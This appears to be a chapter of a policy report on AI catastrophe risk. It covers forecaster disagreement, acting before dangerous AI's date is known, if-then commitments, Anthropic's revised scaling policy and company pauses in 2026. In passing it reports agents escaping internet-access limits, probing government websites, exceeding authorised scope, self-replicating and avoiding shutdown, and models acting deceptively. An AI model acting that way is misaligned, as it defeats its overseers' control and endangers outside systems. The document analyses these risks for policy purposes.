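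More discussion does not necessarily lead forecasters to agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discussed the risk over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

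The two groups expected similar things in the long run. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

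Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If there were no such finding by 2030, the worried group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing. Yet the two groups expected the answer to narrow the gap between the risk estimates of a typical pair, one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5. They expected economic effects and most measures of AI progress to matter even less.

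The question is still open. METR found in the spring that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, which falls between the two answers. The groups also had different cruxes. The sceptics would react most to new lethal technologies and to AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, and the worried group would react most to how well alignment research goes. The same incident could therefore change one group's forecasts and barely affect the other's.

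Each group also said that it would learn a lot from its own peers changing their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have discovered something new, but it can also make one piece of evidence look like several. In November 2026, Christiano and the AI Futures authors all shifted their forecasts towards faster progress after METR's report. The public cannot see most of the report's key evidence. Treating each of these shifts as separate confirmation would count METR's judgement more than once.

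## Why not knowing the date can be a reason to act, or to wait

Nobody can give a reliable date for dangerous AI, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to act or to wait. In September, Christiano called the risk of losing control acute, although his forecast for automated AI research ranged from months to years. A sceptic could treat the same range as a reason to wait until somebody knows more.

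Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

People who want to act now but don't claim to know the date mostly make four arguments: preparation takes time, some harms are permanent, there may never be a warning that everyone accepts, and the outcome may be easier to predict than its timing.

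### Preparation takes time

A safeguard's lead time is the time between the decision to build it and the day it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why lead time matters in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about the landing today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who prefers to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when to begin, and that a person without one is probably procrastinating.

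Russell's aliens have a known arrival date, but the argument also works without one. Let F(t) be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives within t years, and suppose a safeguard needs L years. If work starts now, the chance that the capability arrives first is F(L). If work starts after w years, it is F(L + w). Waiting therefore adds

F(L + w) − F(L)

which is the chance that the capability arrives in the period when an earlier start would have had the safeguard ready.

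The table applies this to a safeguard that takes two years to put in place, using two invented forecasts. Both have a median of ten years, but one is spread widely and the other is concentrated around the median.

| Start of work | Chance that the capability arrives first: wide forecast | Chance that the capability arrives first: concentrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0.2% |
| In one year | 17% | 1% |
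| In two years | 24% | 3% |
| In three years | 30% | 7% |

Whether an early start is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Suppose that a capability that arrives before the safeguard has a 5% chance of leading to a disaster costing $10 trillion, and that the safeguard would halve that chance. Each percentage point in the table is then worth $2.5 billion, so waiting a year costs $17.5 billion on the wide forecast and $2 billion on the concentrated one. If starting a year early costs $5 billion, including any money wasted on the wrong safeguard, the first forecaster should start now and the second should wait.

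For the second forecaster, though, a further year's delay will add two points, worth $5 billion, a year from now, and four points, worth $10 billion, the year after that. On these figures, work should start within a year or two, even though the forecaster does not expect the capability for ten.

The argument is weaker for people who think the danger is very close. Someone who is certain it will arrive within a year gains nothing from a safeguard that takes two years to put in place. People with very short forecasts therefore have more reason to favour quick measures, such as extending a company's existing monitoring to its internal research, over slow ones, such as training a new generation of inspectors.

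### Adding up risk over time

Some dangers continue from month to month instead of arriving once. Researchers describe these with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rates over a period add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event happens during the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the event can happen only once. The gap between cumulative hazard and probability grows as the hazard rises, so a probability of 75% requires a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

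We can apply this to Christiano's September estimates of a 4% chance of irreversible loss of control within one year and 15% within three. These imply a hazard of 0.041 in the first year and 0.163 over all three, which leaves 0.122 for the last two, or 0.061 in each if we divide it evenly. His estimates therefore imply that the hazard rises by about half after the first year. If it had stayed at its first-year level, the three-year figure would have been about 11.5%.

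That inference is fragile, because changing each of his two figures by one point would remove the rise. A constant risk of 5% a year would give 14% over three years. Still, a rising annual risk fits his argument, since the danger he describes depends mostly on systems that nobody has built yet.

It also affects what a slow safeguard can achieve. On this division, about 4 of the 15 points fall in the first year, 6 in the second and 5 in the third. A safeguard that takes two years to build could reduce only the 5 points in the third year if work started now. If work started a year from now, the safeguard would be ready too late to reduce any of the 15.

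A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. Similarly, when an event has a constant hazard rate, the estimate that it is probably still far off can be correct right up to the moment it happens.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental damage generally justifies some restriction on the activity that causes it. Their idea became known as quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

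Suppose a government could build a dam that floods a valley. The valley is equally likely to be ordinary, in which case the dam brings a net gain of $20 million, or precious, in which case it brings a net loss of $10 million. Building now has an expected gain of $5 million. If the government waits a year, it will learn which kind of valley it is, but the gain from a successful dam will fall to $18 million. It would then build only if the valley is ordinary, for an expected gain of $9 million. Waiting is better by $4 million, even though building now is also worthwhile on average.

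Several decisions about AI resemble the dam. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and people could not recover from a permanent loss of control. Waiting before taking such steps has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply similar reasoning to a technology that spreads through an economy. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have widespread harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society becomes more optimistic with each year without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and accelerate once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of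 the damage. If governments cannot set a separate tax for each industry, banning the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen may help.

More surprisingly, they find that a technology that promises faster growth should sometimes be adopted more slowly. In their model, harm grows with the technology's capabilities, and fast growth makes a short delay matter less relative to the enormous benefits still to come. The summary of the published version adds that the potential damage must be large.

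In this model, people become less worried only slowly as years pass without a disaster. Suppose they initially see a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, a disaster would occur at a rate of 10% a year. After five years without one, their estimate should have fallen only to about 13%.

Safeguards can also stop being useful. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread than after. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken over time, even as information improves. Restrictions on closed models also become less effective once open models catch up.

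Irreversibility can also count against caution. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when someone invests in equipment that has only one use. If strict rules led AI researchers to leave a country, relaxing the rules might not bring them back. A patient's death while a useful drug is delayed is also irreversible. Extinction is harder to undo than a bad law, but a government usually has to compare a small change in the chance of extinction with a much more certain loss.

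### Whether a clear warning will come

Yudkowsky doubts that there will be an unmistakable sign of danger to resolve this dilemma. He describes a 1968 experiment in which students completed questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, but of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks that signs of dangerous AI will be more like the smoke, because people will always be able to dispute what they mean.

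He supports this with examples from the history of technology. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, since Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came soon. He acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when the breakthrough really was fifty years away.

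*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that early researchers on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that their predictions led people to look for it. If governments had refused to fund that work until there was proof of damage, the proof would have come later. The analogy supports research and measurement more strongly than it supports costly restrictions on the activity predicted to cause damage.

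The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. The Hugging Face attack was about as public as a warning can be, yet some experts saw it as a rehearsal for a takeover and others as a sign of poor security. But the attack and METR's November report changed what many people believed and what some companies did, so an imperfect warning can still have a large effect. His claim is also hard to refute, because people will dispute almost any event short of disaster. And people can agree in advance on what will count as an alarm, as they do with real fire alarms. Another comment under the essay suggests training people to respond to a chosen signal, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

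### Predicting the outcome without the date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not claim to know when dangerous AI will arrive. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they separate easy predictions from hard ones. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also use the example in the book of an ice cube in warm water, which everyone knows will melt even though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule.

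The distinction between outcome and timing is sound, and it answers people who dismiss a warning merely because it has no date. It is less clear that AI catastrophe is an easy prediction. We know that ice melts because we have seen it happen many times and understand why. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and experts disagree about how one would behave. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, likes the passage as an introduction but objects that the comparison implies near the certainty of a natural law. Kraus (2025) states his criticism in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

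A correct prediction of the outcome does not by itself show that people should act now. The two groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had similar long-run expectations, and disagreed about urgency mainly because they expected different things to happen this century. A confident prediction without a date therefore has to be combined with the lead-time argument. It justifies acting now only if the danger could come before the necessary preparations are finished.

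### The case for waiting

The most practical argument for waiting is that early rules may be bad. Suppose a government had decided in late 2025 that a company must stop when a model's time horizon on METR's tasks passed 20 hours. By May 2026 METR could no longer reliably measure time horizons that long, so the government could not have used the test to decide when to act. A rule based on the size of a model's initial training run would also have become less useful because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after that stage. Legislators can correct such mistakes, but companies and officials who have adapted to a rule often have reasons to keep it.

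Another argument is that society may learn about AI's harms only by using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not a development goes ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that faster adoption makes any harm more likely to come to light.

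A simple version of his model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4. A later benefit counts for 90% as much as an immediate one. Using AI for only the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can stop using it once they know, they have a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.63 today. The total is 0.43, so they should go ahead despite the expected loss in the first period.

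If people cannot stop using AI once they start, full use in both periods has an expected value of −0.38, and the best choice is not to use AI at all. At a 26% chance of damage, however, the best choice is to begin at just under half of full scale, because this reveals something about the danger while limiting the harm that people could not later stop. Gans therefore gives a reason for limited trials even when adoption is irreversible, but his argument for adopting AI quickly depends on being able to stop.

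This matters a great deal for catastrophe, because nobody can learn from a disaster that ends civilisation. Gans mainly considered harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument still partly applies to larger risks, because smaller incidents can reveal them. Investigators learned more from July's attack about how groups of agents misbehave than they could have by staying with weaker models.

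*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by going ahead. With hindsight, it considers the 2023 open letter premature in calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The point about learning is fair, but the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking. The paper still favours an adaptive limit on how fast the technology advances, which preserves the option of stopping if it proves too dangerous.

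Delay can also do harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only people alive today, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because success might greatly extend their lives. For example, a person who has 40 years left, but would have 400 if all went well, would live longer on average by accepting any risk of immediate death below 90%.

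That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, rather than with building it a year later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it only if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who put that chance at 15% would need to think a year of preparation could remove more than a twentieth of the risk, while at 0.08% even removing all of it would not justify the delay on these grounds. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required cut falls to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

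In his introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The future of people not yet born is an obvious one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. But Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), like Bostrom's paper, found that some risk could be worth taking, and that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the choice to the developers.

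Repeated warnings can erode trust. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 4% a year, there is about an 82% chance that five years will pass without one. In that case, a person who gave an accurate warning at the start will look foolish to anyone who took it as a prediction that one would happen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said they normally ignore fire alarms because alarms are so weakly connected with fires. Experts can limit this loss of trust by stating probabilities and saying in advance what would change their minds. Even the expectation of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans cites a study that found that patents on medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability.

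### Whether a pause would make AI safer

Much of this disagreement depends on what people would do with extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines two promises a regulator might make: to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to limit how late any advance in AI may arrive, so that a rival does not take the lead. Whether a regulator can keep both depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

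In Gan's model, an AI lab divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, improving its models and researching safety. Some of the danger comes from running the current model, and it grows the longer people run it. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however fast the lab takes it. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger.

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI would advance from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the lab has at most 30 months. The calculation then runs as follows:

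1. Without safety research, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492.
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

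The lab also needs computing power to develop its AI models, so a practical policy requires more productive safety research than this. In Gan's solution, the lab spends a year entirely on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's model, so improving the AI models would then take an eighth of the lab's supply instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would receive no service until the end of the 30 months, and so would lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

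The 8% should not reassure anyone by itself. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a stricter regime would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, and he says his numbers are not estimates. Gan's model assumes that the lab obeys the rules, the rival does not react and the danger ends once the final system exists. It also assumes that lessons from today's AI systems fully protect people from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge does not carry over, the policy fails even at the productivity he assumes.

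The model is more useful for showing how a pause could help or hurt. If safety research produces nothing, limiting the computing power for capability research makes the lab spend longer with each dangerous AI system, and one such limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. With the usual level of safety research, a short pause helps most at the start. It begins to add risk after about month 16, when the lab's current system is already dangerous and few development steps remain that new safety knowledge could make safer. A lab that waits to pause until the danger is obvious could therefore be pausing at the worst time.

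However, an early pause is not always best. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year-long pause is just after month nine. Gan counts these months from the point when AI has fully automated software engineering, so his results do not show that a pause would be best today.

A monthly ceiling also protects less than it may seem to. Gan calculates that a lab that stayed exactly at his ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. His preferred policy has a much lower risk only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

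### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some people object that arguments like this would justify anything. If the harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it might seem to outweigh every ordinary concern.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth, and that a government is willing to spend $5 million to save a life. The most it should pay depends on how likely the catastrophe is:

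| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Most the government should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | $4 trillion |
| 0.08% | 64,000 | $320 billion |
| One in a million | 80 | $400 million |
| One in a billion | 0.08 | $400,000 |

The first two rows use the median LEAP expert's estimates for 2030 with rapid and slow AI progress. If those estimates are roughly right, ordinary reasoning is enough to justify a safeguard. At a probability of one in a billion, nothing expensive is justified unless we also count the trillions of people who might live in the future. The objection is strongest in that case, because the calculation then multiplies two numbers that nobody can check.

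Sceptics such as Kaplan would presumably reject the first two rows altogether. They would then be disputing the size of the risk, so they would not need the general objection to small probabilities.

The objection does apply to some measures even if the total risk is large, because a particular measure may change that risk very little. If the chance of catastrophe were 4% and a small country's audit law reduced it by one part in a million, the probability would fall by only 4 in 100 million. The law's supporters should defend it by pointing to its more ordinary benefits. The same caution applies to claims that AI must arrive soon because it might let people live for centuries, since an enormous benefit can dominate a calculation as easily as an enormous harm.

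### Which measures this supports

The case for acting before the date is known is strongest for measures that take a long time to prepare and that people would not much regret if the danger came late. Protecting AI companies from theft is one such measure. Christiano thinks it would take months, and it would also stop ordinary spies and criminals. Harder tests, independent investigators, better defences for hospitals and safety research also qualify. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger would be especially useful, because Gan's results depend heavily on that amount.

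They also support extra caution before irreversible steps, such as releasing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer could first give a limited group of users access to the model and watch what happens. This would provide much of the learning that Gans wants while keeping the option to stop.

Not knowing the date does not justify a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits however the evidence turns out. It also does not justify fixing detailed technical rules for many years, or pausing without doing the work the pause is meant to allow. And it does not justify doing nothing until there is proof, because some preparations would then start too late.

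A general slowdown today is harder to judge. It makes sense to someone who shares Christiano's estimates, expects companies to use the time well and thinks rivals can be persuaded to slow down too. Someone who accepts LEAP's figures, or who doubts that a slowdown would hold, can reasonably reject it. But both people could support giving a government the legal power and the inspectors to halt a dangerous project. That preparation may take years, and the government could still decide later when to use the power, based on what AI systems can do instead of on a date.

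## Tying action to observed capabilities instead of dates

A government with the legal power to halt a dangerous AI project would still have to decide when to use it. With an if-then commitment, a company or government tries to settle this in advance, without forecasting a date, by promising to take a specified precaution once it observes a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counts METR and Paul Christiano among the idea's other pioneers.

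### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example concerns help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches what he calls a tripwire if its advice could give a malicious person with some time and money, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. Its developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must protect its weights so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing development when it sees that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

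Someone also has to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment, seeing whether novices could make a real weapon with the model's help, is out of the question. Developers can run a laboratory trial with harmless materials instead, as Hong and colleagues did, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most tests are quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be dangerous, but it could do well and still be far from the tripwire. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the developer takes the precaution when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

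People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment to take precautions once it is observed. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year can expect the precautions soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect companies to spend little beyond the cost of testing.

### How wide the safety margin must be

The margin has to allow for how far capability will rise while the developer prepares the precaution. If capability doubles every d months and preparation takes L months, the alarm must go off when capability is still below the dangerous level by a factor of

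m = 2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of four months and a precaution that takes six months, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the danger began at a time horizon of 100 hours, the alarm would have to go off at about 35 hours. The table shows the results for other figures.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Factor | Alarm for a danger at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.8 | 55 hours |
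| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months, including 2 for testing | 4 | 25 hours |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 | 12.5 hours |

Testing time counts because capability keeps rising during the tests.

Current tests can barely support such an alarm. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. If time horizons double every four months, an alarm set at 16 hours would give six months' notice only of dangers that begin at about 45 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 17.4 hours, would have set it off in April 2026, and a precaution that takes six months to prepare would have been ready in October.

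If-then commitments therefore still require some forecasting. A developer has to predict how fast capability will rise over the next several months, rather than when dangerous AI will arrive. That is an easier question, and people can soon check the answer. But a short-term forecast can still miss a sudden change in the trend, which is when the margin matters most. A developer could guard against this by using a factor of eight instead of 2.8, but it would then have to take precautions earlier, and more often for models that turned out to be harmless. People who expect slow progress and people who fear a feedback loop would still disagree about how wide the margin should be.

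### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since then, 11 companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the measures were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it released a third version without that promise.

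Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

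A test with a safety margin gives a warning well before anyone can prove there is a danger, so some ambiguity is unavoidable. Anthropic took precautions in these unclear cases. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but an unclear result was weak evidence that they should.

Williams and Freund see competition from rivals as Anthropic's main justification. If Anthropic slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic says it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

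Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, have become recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but it grades its own progress towards them.

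The change is especially important for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is close to this threshold, although METR used a later baseline and did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. At the new threshold, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals on its list, which it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic could therefore reach the threshold quite soon and be required to do very little in response.

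Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments and will rely instead on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

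Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that openness about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They have a point, since few people can plan around such a promise. But they also acknowledge that the promise made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger. They worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. In 2024, Karnofsky himself had warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

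### Whether rules or incidents made companies stop

OpenAI's early framework also had a rule for stopping development. As quoted in Karnofsky's 2024 paper, it allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or below after safeguards, so a "critical" rating would have meant a halt. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical cyber level in September 2026, OpenAI released it with restrictions. The comparison is imperfect because the early rule applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the 2026 rating describes what the model can do.

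The table shows the main occasions on which Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards or held something back. The August information comes from the companies' own accounts and Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The information on the pause and the shelved release in late September comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

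| Date | Action | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic introduces stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Rule set in advance |
| Early August 2026 | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stronger controls | Rule: it could not rule out the Critical level |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delays its largest planned run until 28 August | Mainly the Hugging Face incident, though the possible Critical rating may have contributed |
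| August 2026 | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Incidents during its own tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers | Rule: Critical level reached |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI pauses all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Incident: an agent in training got past limits on its internet access |
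| Late September 2026 | OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour |

Rules set in advance led to stronger safeguards and to narrow limits on access and internal work. The broader halts in training came mostly after incidents. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's late-September pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, which would make it a response to an incident too. The shelved release fits neither group neatly. Tests prompted the decision, but they showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which is a matter of tendency rather than capability.

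This pattern is unsurprising, because the companies had written their rules mostly about capabilities, while the summer's incidents revealed bad tendencies and weak barriers. Companies could write similar rules about behaviour. For example, a company could promise that if its agents attacked a system outside their test, it would stop similar runs until independent investigators had explained the attack. OpenAI has said it will resume training once it is confident that it has additional safeguards, but without stated criteria, outsiders cannot tell when it has met that condition.

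*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. That line may have been too cautious, since those models have not caused a catastrophe. But a company could give the same reason every time one of its models crossed a line, until the first disaster. A commitment is therefore much stronger if someone outside the company decides whether the company may move the line.

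### Preparing without ranking the futures

An if-then commitment covers only dangers that someone thought to write down, and it does not prepare a government for the day when the precautions fail. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose that governments prepare for many futures without first ranking them by likelihood. The capabilities in this case belong to the government, such as being able to cut off a runaway model's computing power. The method works as follows:

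1. Planners collect scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. They vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios in each group.
2. For each scenario, they ask whether a capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects.
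3. The government chooses a rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, and uses the ratings to set its priorities.

In one scenario, a model copies itself to rented computers. Planners can ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would need to shut the model down, even if they do not know how likely the scenario is.

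Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not anticipated a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks that assessors consider less likely than one in 100,000 a year. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even if AI progressed slowly, which is roughly one in 5,000 or 6,000 a year and well above that minimum. But the two-year limit could still exclude a danger expected in three years, even if the government needed all three years to prepare.

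In a small pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues assessed 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and they do not hold strongly to the results. Most ranking rules put mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. But when they counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities with no substitute for any of them, so lacking any one of the 12 could defeat the whole response.

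The method leaves out probabilities, but it still weights the scenarios by counting them all equally, so the result depends on which ones planners include. Mengesha and colleagues note that terrorism accounted for 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier US exercise, which skewed the list of capabilities it produced. A government with a limited budget would also have to choose between preparing for AI and preparing for floods, which it could hardly do without some idea of how likely each is. The method is more useful for deciding how to spend money already set aside for AI emergencies.

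Sarma and colleagues, who also favour planning by scenario, recommend observable triggers for reassessing the plans. Their examples include an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. According to METR's spring findings, AI systems came close to the first trigger where progress was easy to check. Governments would probably agree more easily on a trigger for reviewing their plans than on one for stopping development, but a review could leave the plans unchanged.

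### The case for slowing down now

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, without waiting for another tripwire, because they are not yet ready to stop safely if they reach one. In his first lecture, he said that much of the risk over three years comes later in that period, but that there is meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. That leaves developers little time to prepare to stop safely after they reach a tripwire.

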